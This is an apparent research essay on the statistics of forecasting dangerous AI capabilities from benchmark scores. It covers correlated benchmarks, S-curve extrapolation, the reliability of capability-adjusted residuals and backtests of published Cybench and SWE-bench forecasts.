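If each source's error has variance v, the average of m independent sources has an error variance of v/m, and the average of n correlated sources has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. At that r, five benchmarks are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.73), or about 1.3 independent ones. Ten are also worth about 1.3, and the total can never exceed 1/0.73, or about 1.37, however many are added. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the information added by one more correlated expert as "usually very little". But adding one equally precise source with independent errors would raise the total from 1.3 to 2.3.

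The formula assumes that the sources have no systematic bias, that their errors have the same variance, and that every pair of errors correlates equally. Clemen and Winkler concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution. The assumption of equal correlation is less restrictive if the analyst takes a plain average. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), a study of professional forecasters, uses only the average spread of the errors and their average dependence to describe how accuracy improves with group size.

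r must also be the correlation between the sources' errors, which is a harder condition to meet. Epoch AI's 0.73 is a correlation between scores, so using it for r treats whatever the scores have in common as error. That is roughly right for an analyst trying to learn about S, because G is then a source of error. For an analyst trying to measure G, the shared part is the signal, and five benchmarks are much better than one. If G is all they share, it accounts for 73% of the variance in one benchmark's scores and 93% of the variance in the average of five.

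The correlation of 0.73 also comes partly from comparing old models with new ones. If the correlation among models of the same age were 0.3, five benchmarks would provide about as much information as 2.3 independent ones.

Agreement among forecasters has the same weakness. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model experts who each form an opinion by weighting the available clues. Their opinions become more alike as the clues become more correlated. Studies they cite found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between experts in economic modelling. In the paper's model, if AI benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.73, two forecasters who each average five benchmarks, with none in common, and make no random mistakes would produce forecasts that correlate at 0.93. A panel that agrees on a date may therefore offer little more evidence than one of its members.

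### Unrelated series that rise together

Two series can also appear closely related when they share no cause. Granger and Newbold (1974) showed this in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* using random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated walks, each 50 steps long. A standard test at the 5% level should have flagged about 5 pairs as related, but it flagged 76. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship 96% of the time, and the five walks accounted for an average of 59% of the variation in the sixth.

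The test fails because it treats 50 values as 50 independent pieces of evidence, when each value is mostly a copy of the one before. Collecting a longer series makes the problem worse, as Giles (2015) explains in *Illustrating spurious regressions*.

These random walks had no overall direction, whereas benchmark scores climb. Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* gives a closer parallel, comparing attendance at American League baseball games with US GDP per person over 47 years. Both series grew for decades, and GDP accounts for 94% of the variation in attendance. But year-to-year changes in GDP account for only 0.5% of the variation in year-to-year changes in attendance.

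Trend forecasts of AI are especially prone to this problem. If a forecaster keeps only the models that set a new record, the series of scores can never fall. Any two such series will correlate positively over time, whatever the benchmarks measure. A close fit between G and a danger score is therefore weak evidence that a forecast of one can be converted into a forecast of the other.

Granger and Newbold proposed comparing changes instead of levels, which reduced false findings from 76% to 8% with a single predictor. They did not think this would always work and suggested analysing both. For AI models, the test is whether danger scores jump most between the same releases as G does. But few models set records, and subtracting one noisy score from another doubles the noise variance, so this test could easily miss a real relationship.

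Krakauer still found correlations after removing a straight-line trend, which makes pure coincidence less likely. But subtracting a straight line removes only steady growth, and the random walks in Granger and Newbold's experiment produced false positives without any steady growth.

### Reading a date from an S-curve

A percentage score follows an S-curve even when the underlying ability grows steadily. Suppose the invented example includes a hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 180, so a model at the danger threshold scores 50%. With a slope of 0.1, the ECI equation gives last year's best model a score of 2.7% and this year's 8.3%. An S-curve through these two scores reaches 50% in exactly 2 years.

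On a test of 100 questions, chance gives the second score a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The fitted curve reaches 50% in 3.8 years if this year's model scores 2.8 points lower, and in 1.4 years if it scores 2.8 points higher. Results from older models do little to narrow this range because they are all close to zero. Ability in this example grows at a constant rate, so the whole error comes from measuring it on the flat part of the curve.

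Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this problem is general. The standard S-curve follows the equation

```
growth of y = k × y × (1 − y/M)
```

where k is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. When y is 5% of M, the bracket equals 0.95, and the curve looks almost the same as an exponential with no ceiling. Early data can therefore pin down k but say very little about M or about the turning point, where growth starts to slow. In practice, curves fitted early tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. One such forecast, published in July 2020, predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher.

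Better data may not help. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) found in *Predictability* that even error-free simulated data was not enough to date an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrived.

Knowing the ceiling helps, and a score measured as a percentage has a known ceiling of 100%. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a series passes a third of its ceiling. They would consider trusting it only if the ceiling is known independently, and the forecaster may also need to know whether the curve is symmetrical. Time horizons have no known ceiling, so they are harder to forecast with an S-curve.

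Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They estimated that the turning point was 6 June 2025. This type of curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, released two months after the turning point, had a time horizon of about 3 hours, which implies a ceiling below roughly 6 hours. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Both measurements are noisy, but they show no sign of levelling off.

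Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own. They also tried a second version, in which a model's time horizon is the product of a base ability and a reasoning factor. The logarithm of that product is a sum, much like G + S. Using the same data, this version put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026, a year later than the single curve's turning point.

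Forecasting G and converting the result into a danger score avoids some of the problems at the bottom of the curve, but the conversion still requires an estimate of the danger benchmark's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its own difficulty estimates are too high for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. In the invented example, overestimating the difficulty by 6 points would make the forecast date 6 months too late.

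The curve is also flat at the top. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130, today's best model would score 93%, and a model at the danger threshold should score 99%. But if 3% of the answer key is wrong, scores stop at about 97%. A forecaster waiting for a score of 99% would never see one, even though models pass the danger threshold in 2 years.

Time-horizon estimates become similarly imprecise once models can do nearly all the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every five months. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

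Errors in the estimated human working times can bias time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting these errors might lower the 50% time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but does not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If the doubling rate stays the same, a 30% reduction is equivalent to two or three months of progress.

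### Prediction without an explanation

A forecaster might reply that predicting a date doesn't require knowing why L rises. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) supports the general point, arguing that prediction needs only a dependable association and that a "wrong" equation can sometimes predict better than the true one. Shmueli divides the expected squared error of a prediction into randomness that no equation can remove, the squared bias from using the wrong equation, and the variance from estimating the equation with limited data. A good prediction needs a low total, which can include more bias than a good explanation allows.

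Ignoring S can therefore be sensible. Suppose S grows by 2 points a year, but the data are poor and an analyst's unbiased estimate of that growth has a standard error of 5 points. Leaving S out adds 2², or 4, to the expected squared error of the growth rate, while including the estimate adds 5², or 25. Leaving S out gives the better forecast as long as its true growth is smaller than the standard error of the estimate.

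The reply holds as long as the mix of training that ties S to G stays the same. If developers have always put the same share of effort into hacking exercises, S might gain 1 point for every 2 points of G. When G rises by 8 points a year, S then rises by 4 and L by 12. Extending the trend in L gives the right date, even if the analyst doesn't know about S. If general progress then doubles in speed, a forecast based on the calendar gives the wrong date, but the link between G and L still holds, so an analyst who notices the change in G can correct the forecast.

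If developers stop the exercises, the link no longer holds. L then rises by only 8 points a year, and the last 24 points take 3 years instead of the 2 extrapolated from the trend.

The reply also doesn't help anyone deciding whether to change how models are trained. A government may want to know if filtering virology papers out of training data would delay a dangerous model by a year. It can't learn that from past trends if no developer in the record filtered its data. The answer depends on the causal effect of filtering on S.

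Forecasts of danger are unusually likely to change the training mix, because people make them to act on them. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty with epidemics, where people can respond to a grim forecast by keeping apart and so prevent the predicted outcome. If a 2-year forecast leads every developer to filter its data, and models then take 3 years to cross the threshold, the forecast will look a year too early. A later analyst would need to know about the filtering to judge the forecast fairly.

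## Theory: when a capability-adjusted residual can be recovered

No test directly measures S, the part of a model's ability in a dangerous field that general capability doesn't account for, so analysts have to estimate it, usually with the capability-adjusted residual. Calculating the residual means subtracting one noisy score from another that is correlated with it, so the result is often much less reliable than either score.

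### Computing the residual

The calculation is simplest with standardised scores, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the danger score D, the general capability score G and their correlation r. The straight line that best predicts D from G then has a slope of r, so

```
residual = D − r × G
```

Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between general capability and WMDP's cybersecurity questions. If r is 0.86, a model two standard deviations above average in general capability is expected to score 1.72 standard deviations above average on those questions. If it scores 2 above average, its residual is +0.28.

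In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) examined residuals as a measure of how much a person changes between two tests. They concluded that such scores are rarely useful, however carefully an analyst refines them, and noted that their argument also applies to other differences between two measures.

A residual has no correlation with G among the models used to fit the line, but it does correlate with D. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* makes this point about research on ageing, where the residual is a person's test score minus the score predicted from their brain damage. The residual's correlation with D is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between G and D, so it is 0.51 when r is 0.86. A model that is noticed for setting a record on a danger benchmark will therefore tend to have a positive residual, and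 some of that residual will be due to luck.

### How much of a residual is noise

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models. Call the reliabilities of the two scores r_DD and r_GG. All the noise in D carries over into the residual. The noise in G is multiplied by r before the subtraction, so it adds r² times its variance. The residual's total variance is 1 − r², and its reliability is whatever share of that is not noise:

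```
reliability = 1 − [(1 − r_DD) + r²(1 − r_GG)] / (1 − r²)
            = (r_DD + r² × r_GG − 2r²) / (1 − r²)
```

At r = 0.86, the residual's total variance is 0.26. If both scores have a reliability of 0.95, noise contributes 0.087, a third of the total, and the residual's reliability is about 0.67. If both have a reliability of 0.90, noise contributes twice as much and the residual's reliability falls to about 0.33. The table gives the residual's reliability at other correlations.

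| Correlation between D and G | Both reliabilities 0.95 | Both reliabilities 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Psychological studies have produced both reliable and unreliable residuals. One sample in *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* answered a rumination questionnaire twice. The two scores had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 but correlated at only 0.55, and the residual had a reliability of 0.90. The reaction times in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* were nearly as reliable, at 0.91 to 0.93, but they correlated so strongly with each other that the difference and residual scores had reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.25.

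The best estimate of a single model's real residual is its observed residual multiplied by the residual's reliability. If a model scores 10 points above prediction on a virology test, its real residual is probably about 7 points when the reliability is 0.67, and about 3 points when it is 0.33.

Long benchmarks can reach a reliability of 0.95, but short ones may not. Cybench has 40 tasks. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each one, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 8 points. Real noise is somewhat lower, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are out of reach. With 8 points of noise, the reliability is about 0.84 if the scores of all the models have a standard deviation of 20 points, but about 0.38 among similar models whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

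The correlation is also uncertain. With 26 models and an observed correlation of 0.86, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 0.94. Across that interval, the residual's reliability could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.85, even if both scores are known to have a reliability of 0.95.

The formula assumes that the errors in D and G are independent. Cronbach and Furby call two scores "linked" when they come from the same sitting or the same observer, and linked scores usually correlate more strongly than independent ones. Benchmark scores are linked when one tester runs both benchmarks with the same prompts and token limit. If shared errors contributed 0.02 of the 0.86 correlation and both reliabilities were 0.90, the residual's reliability would be 0.46 instead of the 0.33 the formula gives.

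Subtracting G from D without fitting a line, as an analyst might do with a model's general ECI and Cyber ECI, has the same problem. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the reliability of such a difference as (r_DD + r_GG − 2r)/(2 − 2r). If D and G have a correlation of 0.86, the difference has a reliability of 0.64 when both scores have reliabilities of 0.95, and 0.29 when both have reliabilities of 0.90.

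### Does a danger score add anything to a general one?

Exam boards face a similar question when they decide whether to report subscores, which are marks for one part of a larger exam. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the candidate's true subscore better than the total mark does. The true subscore is the average mark the candidate would get on that part over many equivalent versions of the exam.

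*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applied the test to an American exam for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The mathematics subscore accounted for 85% of the variance in true mathematics subscores and the total mark for 76%, so the mathematics subscore was worth reporting. In reading, social studies and science, the total mark predicted the true subscore better than the observed subscore did. In a survey of 25 exams, 16 had no subscore worth reporting.

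Short tests are especially misleading about a candidate's relative strengths. Sinharay and colleagues divided the mathematics and science questions into three similar sets, each with ten questions per subject. On the first set, 373 candidates did well in science and poorly in mathematics. On each of the other two sets, only about half of them scored higher in science than in mathematics. Two short tests could likewise mislead a developer into concluding that a model is strong in biology and weak in hacking.

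If G doesn't include the danger benchmark and the errors are independent, the benchmark accounts for a share r_DD (its reliability) of the variance in true danger scores, and G accounts for r²/r_DD, where r is the benchmark's correlation with G. Under Haberman's test, the benchmark is therefore the better predictor whenever its reliability is higher than its correlation with G. For the WMDP cybersecurity questions, the reliability would have to be above 0.86.

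A benchmark with a reliability of 0.90 would pass, but if G's reliability were also 0.90, the residual's reliability would be only 0.33. A benchmark can therefore be worth running even when its residuals are mostly noise. Haberman found that residuals would have low reliability in existing educational tests, so Sinharay and colleagues advise caution about them.

With few models, the test result may be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method does not account for sampling variability, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to add standard significance tests.

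### Does the residual predict harm?

A residual could be reliable and still have nothing to do with danger. To find out whether it matters, an analyst needs some measure of harm, such as how much each model helps people in a supervised laboratory trial. The partial correlation between D and the harm measure H is the correlation that remains after subtracting what G predicts from both:

```
partial correlation = (r_DH − r_DG × r_HG) / √((1 − r_DG²)(1 − r_HG²))
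```

Suppose that D and H correlate at 0.80, and that general capability, G, correlates at 0.90 with D and 0.85 with H. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765, between D and H. Dividing the remaining 0.035 by √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)), or 0.23, gives a partial correlation of 0.15.

With 26 models, the number of chat models Ren and colleagues had, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.26 to 0.52, so the danger benchmark could contain a fair amount of extra information about harm or none at all. An interval around 0.15 would need about 167 independent models to exclude zero.

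The danger benchmark also adds little in absolute terms. G alone accounts for 72.3% of the variance in harm, and G and D together account for 72.9%. *Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that this kind of gain cannot exceed the residual's reliability, so a noisy residual limits how much a danger benchmark can add even if the real S matters a great deal.

Models from one family aren't independent observations. A developer often builds several models from the same base model or training data, so if one of them is unexpectedly good at hacking, the others probably are too. Suppose the 26 models come from five families, and that residuals within a family correlate at 0.7 for both D and H. The 26 models then provide as much information for estimating a partial correlation as 26/(1 + 4.2 × 0.7²), or about 8.5, independent models, where 4.2 is the average family size minus one. The interval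 widens to roughly −0.65 to 0.79.

Large public leaderboards have the same problem. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones, according to Kearns. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, so even unrelated models are not a random sample.

A single model family can also create a correlation. If one company's models are especially good at long autonomous tasks, they may do well on both a hacking benchmark and a trial of real attacks. The partial correlation would then partly reflect that company's training and might not hold for other developers' models.

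### Why a noisy control removes too little

An analyst can subtract only the measured G, which contains some error. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the consequences with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. Westfall and Yarkoni found a spurious link in 92% of 10,000 simulations that used these noisy ratings.

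General capability scores are far more reliable than those ratings, but they also correlate much more strongly with danger scores, so even a little noise in them distorts the partial correlation. Suppose G has a reliability of 0.90 and correlates with D and H at 0.90 and 0.85, as before. If D and H were related only through true general capability, they would correlate at 0.765/0.90, or 0.85. The formula would then give a partial correlation of 0.37 when the correct answer is zero.

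Collecting more models makes this error look more convincing. The spurious 0.37 would reach statistical significance in a standard test about 45% of the time with 26 independent models and about 97% of the time with 100.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. They tested this on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Psychologists believe that both questionnaires measure the same three traits, among others, so for those traits neither version should add to the other's prediction of behaviour. Westfall and Yarkoni often found that both versions made separate contributions when they used ordinary regression, but almost never when they used structural models.

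When the reliability of G is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values. In the example where D and H have an observed correlation of 0.80, their partial correlation is 0.15 if G is measured without error, −0.03 if its reliability is 0.95, and −0.36 if its reliability is 0.90. An analyst who doesn't know which of these reliabilities is right can't tell whether the partial correlation is positive or negative.

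### Choosing the general score

Averaging many benchmarks makes G more reliable. If the benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.73, the median that Epoch AI found, averaging about seven of them gives a reliability of 0.95. But if the correlation is only 0.3, as it might be among models of the same age, reaching 0.95 takes about 44 benchmarks. These figures are correct only if everything the benchmarks share is general capability.

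The general score must leave out the danger benchmark and benchmarks closely related to it. Suppose G is the average of ten standardised benchmarks, three of which test hacking, and a developer gives a model specialised training that raises all its hacking scores by one standard deviation and leaves its other scores unchanged. G rises by 0.3, so the predicted hacking score rises by about 0.3. The residual then rises by only about 0.7, because the rest of the gain has been counted as general capability.

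The ECI is fairly safe in this respect for cybersecurity, since it contains almost no hacking benchmarks. Its coding tests are a harder case because coding skill helps with hacking. Keeping them in the index takes some of what makes a model useful to an attacker out of the residual, but dropping them leaves ordinary programming ability in it.

For WMDP, an analyst should also subtract a score for harmless biology and chemistry, as the four-axis results suggested. But that score will correlate with WMDP even more closely than G does, so the new residual will probably be noisier.

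### Comparing different generations of models

Using the residual also means assuming that a danger benchmark relates to general capability in the same way for old and new models. Suppose a hacking score rose by 2 percentage points per ECI point among older models, but rises by 3 among models that reason at length before answering. A new reasoning model 10 ECI points above the last of the older models would be predicted to gain 20 percentage points but would actually gain 30. Its residual would be +10 even if it were typical of its generation.

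Stricter refusals lower new models' residuals even if the models know as much as before. New models may also have seen some of the questions in training, which raises their residuals. Because each change affects a whole generation, averaging over more new models does not remove its effect.

The general score, G, can also change meaning. Benchmark designers write tests that separate the best current models, and many recent tests involve mathematics, coding and reasoning. A capability index that adds these tests gives more weight to the skills that developers have been improving. G then rises faster than it would on the old mix of tests, and residuals in other fields fall even if the models' abilities there haven't changed.

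One check is to fit the line to older models and see whether the average residual of newer ones is close to zero. Another is to run the same full set of benchmarks on both generations. Neither check can show whether a general shift comes from the benchmark or from a real change in S across the industry. If every leading developer starts training on hacking exercises, all the new models will have positive residuals, and an analyst who refits the line to those models will remove the real change in S from the residuals.

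The most important comparison is usually the least reliable, because the model that concerns a safety team often has the highest general capability so far. No models of similar capability exist, so its predicted danger score has to be extrapolated from less capable ones.

### Dependence on the scale

The extrapolated curve depends on the units. Suppose three models with ECI values of 130, 140 and 150 score 27%, 50% and 73% on a danger benchmark, and a new model with an ECI of 160 scores 92%. A straight line through the three older percentages predicts 96%, so the new model's residual is −4 percentage points.

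An analyst could instead convert each percentage p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The three older models also lie on a straight line in these units, but this line predicts 88% for the new model, so its residual is +4 points. Depending on the scale, the same four scores make the new model look either safer or more dangerous than expected from its general capability.

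A third option is to express the danger score in ECI points. On the logit line, an ordinary model would need an ECI of about 164 to score 92%, so the new model is about 4 ECI points ahead in this field. This agrees with the logit result but does not independently confirm it, because the ECI equation uses the same S-curve.

In 2026 critics of AI measurement argued that capability, unlike temperature, has no natural unit. Without one, it is harder to choose the right scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. The ECI appears to measure the size of the gaps between models as well as their order, but those sizes depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape, which may be shifted or stretched. Under that assumption, going from 27% to 50% on any given test is the same improvement as going from 50% to 73%. If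 each benchmark could follow its own curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. METR estimated a time horizon of just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that increase is larger than the entire increase up to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic scale it is only about 1.3 doublings. A residual calculated in hours would therefore depend mainly on the few newest models.

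These arguments are a serious problem for residuals, because subtracting one score from another only makes sense if equal differences mean the same thing along the whole scale. They don't rule out every comparison. If a model ranks eighth in general capability but first on a hacking benchmark, it outscores seven generally stronger models on that benchmark, and no order-preserving change of units can reverse that, although noise could. An analyst can also calculate the residual on several reasonable scales and report it only if its sign is the same on all of them.

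### Possible remedies

Multidimensional item response models estimate several abilities at once. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum of the abilities passes through an S-curve to give a predicted score. In principle, one ability could be general and another specific to hacking or weapons, so there would be no need to subtract one observed score from another.

These models can separate two abilities only if the data distinguish them. The four-axis version of the ECI, for instance, grouped WMDP with ordinary science, so it had no separate measure of hazardous knowledge. Sinharay and colleagues repeat a warning to exam boards not to "try to extract something that is not there" with a more elaborate model. They recommend designing tests to measure separate skills from the start. For AI, that would mean giving the same models several tests of hazardous abilities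 and several tests of harmless ones in the same field.

Sinharay and colleagues also report that multidimensional statistical models give much the same results as a simpler weighted average of the subscore and the total. With a correlation of 0.86 and a reliability of 0.90 for D, the best estimate of an AI model's true danger score gives D a weight of 0.62 and G a weight of 0.33. This estimate accounts for 93% of the variance in true danger scores, compared with 90% for D alone. It is more accurate on average, but it pulls unusual models towards their expected level, so a safety team could miss a rare specialist.

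Another remedy is Kearns's structured model, which separates capability from model size. Kearns fitted it to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tests. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, while the three largest factors in the structured model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

The adjustment for size may explain little of that change. Converting the scores to logits without adjusting for size split the variance into 41%, 37% and 14%, which is almost the same. Removing the size trend from each test separately reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of why the tests correlate.

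The structured model's advantage in prediction is also uncertain. Its average error on left-out tests was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns included no safety benchmarks and does not claim that the results are causal. The method would be difficult to use on the most advanced models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

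Comparing only models released at about the same time removes the shared trend, but it also reduces the real differences between models while the noise stays the same. Suppose that progress over several years accounts for three quarters of the variance in both D and G, and that both have a reliability of 0.95 in the full sample. Among models of the same period, the reliability of each is only 0.80, and the correlation between D and G falls from 0.86 to 0.44. The residual's reliability rises only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70.

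The main benefit of fitting the slope within a single period is a fairer prediction. In this example, a model one unit ahead of its contemporaries in G should be 0.44 units ahead in D, but a line fitted to all years predicts 0.86. The pooled line would therefore make a typical strong model look less dangerous than expected. However, a single period may contain only five or ten models, many from the same families, so the new slope is very uncertain.

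### When general capability causes the danger

All these methods treat general capability as a confounder. But an attacker may benefit from a model mainly because it plans well, notices mistakes and explains procedures clearly. General capability is then part of the causal path from training to harm, and adjusting for it removes much of the danger the analyst wants to measure, so a ranking by residuals can put a weak specialist above a stronger and more dangerous model.

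We can't tell from the correlations whether general capability is a confound or a cause. In the earlier example, H correlated with G at 0.85 and the partial correlation between D and H was 0.15. These numbers would be the same whether general capability caused the harm or a third factor, such as better training data, raised both capability and harm. If general capability caused the harm, a developer reassured by the 0.15 would overlook the main source of danger.

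The strength of the objection differs across the three questions that people ask about danger scores. It is right about timing, because the date depends on when L, the sum of G and S, crosses the threshold. A forecaster should therefore leave G in the score. If S is zero and stays there, the residual is zero today and will still be zero when models become dangerous. Residuals are useful to a forecaster only for checking whether the link between G and danger scores is changing.

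Testing a benchmark's specificity, meaning whether it contains information that general capability (G) doesn't, requires adjusting for G. If WMDP adds nothing to G, a rising WMDP score is no evidence of danger beyond the rise in G, but the rise in G may be dangerous enough on its own. A government could then track the risk with a general index and spend its testing budget on trials that measure harm more directly.

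Answering the question about excess also requires an adjustment, because excess is how far a model departs from its expected level. A residual can reveal specialised training, filtered data or frequent refusals if it is reliable and doesn't depend on the choice of scale. It may still understate the effect of what a developer did. Suppose training on hacking exercises adds 4 points to S and also improves the model's coding, which adds 2 points to G. L then rises by 6, but the residual rises by only 4. A safety team deciding how strongly to protect the model needs to know about the full 6-point increase.

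## Backtests: forecasts compared with what happened

An analyst who only wants to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive needs to know whether forecasts based on general capability are more accurate than forecasts that leave it out. Analysts can check this by backtesting, in which they fit a method to older models, use it to predict newer models' scores, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. A forecast published in advance is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the method after seeing the results.

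### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two fit an S-curve directly from that input to the score. The other four fit a straight line from the input to a measure of general capability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score.

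The backtests used two measures of general capability. One was PC-1, calculated without the benchmark being forecast and only from models already released at the time. The other was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. Elo ratings don't saturate, and most commercial models have one, but they measure what people like in a chat, which depends only partly on ability. Elo and PC-1 shared 74% of their variance.

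Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 open-weight chat models, released between March 2023 and September 2024, and six general benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They counted errors only for models that no earlier model (or, for the compute routes, no model with less compute) had outscored. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where 0.1 is a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

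| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Going through PC-1 reduced the error of the date-based forecast by about a third. The shape of the curve can't explain the improvement, because a straight line followed by an S-curve is just another S-curve:

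```
capability = c × date + d
score      = σ(e × capability + f)
           = σ(ec × date + ed + f)
```

The direct route fits σ(a × date + b), the same form as the indirect route, so the indirect route must do better because it estimates the curve from more data. The direct route can use only the few record-setting models, while the indirect route's step from capability to score uses every model. PC-1 also combines several benchmarks, so an odd result on one of them matters less.

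The indirect route doesn't always help. Forecasting from compute through Elo gave the largest error, perhaps because the compute figures leave out the later training that turns a raw model into a pleasant chatbot, and people's preferences depend heavily on that training.

Pimpale and colleagues also tested the second step alone, using each model's actual capability instead of a forecast of it. The error was 0.068 with PC-1 and 0.080 with Elo. Even with a perfect forecast of general capability, the typical miss would have been about 7 points, only slightly less than the 8 points for the full forecast from release date. Converting capability into a benchmark score seems to have been harder than predicting capability. The comparison is rough because the 7 points are an average over all the models, while the 8 points cover only the record-setters.

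These results come from few record-setting models and from test periods as short as two months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts two years ahead. Some of the scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, which had the highest Elo rating in the sample, scored 1% on hard mathematics problems, while the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 17%. The larger model probably gave its answers in a format that could not be marked automatically. None of the six benchmarks measured a dangerous capability.

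### Forecasts for January 2026

In the same paper, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three tests of autonomous work. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Cybench is the set of 40 hacking tasks described earlier, and RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning. They predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. This method was second-best in the backtest, but they used it because many commercial models lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

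The forecasts also depended on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance out of a model with better tools, prompts or repeated attempts. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple set-up with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs this way, while the best public set-up using the same model fixed 62.2%. The team therefore made one forecast from its own simple runs and another that added the best published results.

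The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up and 87% with strong elicitation. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with the model using only a command line and a file editor, and 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The strong-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high. The simple forecast was about 23 points too low, and its curve doesn't reach 77% until early 2027, more than a year after Sonnet 4.5 did.

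On Cybench, the forecasts were 55% with the simple set-up and 66% with strong elicitation. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, a level the strong-elicitation curve reaches around May 2026. Sonnet 4.5 had ten attempts at each task, which makes its score higher than it would be with one. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 100% of a subset of Cybench.

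Pimpale and colleagues had expected Cybench scores to reach 90% with strong elicitation in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Mythos Preview scored 100% on a subset of the benchmark in April 2026, the first month of that interval. If the interval was well calibrated, the chance of reaching 90% before it began was only about 1 in 40, so this result was close to the earliest they had thought plausible. The subset may have been easier than the full benchmark, but the score was 10 percentage points above the forecast threshold, which leaves a good deal of room for that difference.

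The Cybench forecast was based on little data. In the simple set-up, no model solved more than 8 of the 40 tasks (20%), so all the points lay on the flat lower part of the S-curve. On RE-Bench, the forecast date for matching human experts was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

### Where the error came from

A forecast that first predicts general capability, then uses it to predict a benchmark score, can fail in three ways. General capability can rise faster than expected, the relationship between capability and the benchmark can change, or testers can get higher scores from the same model.

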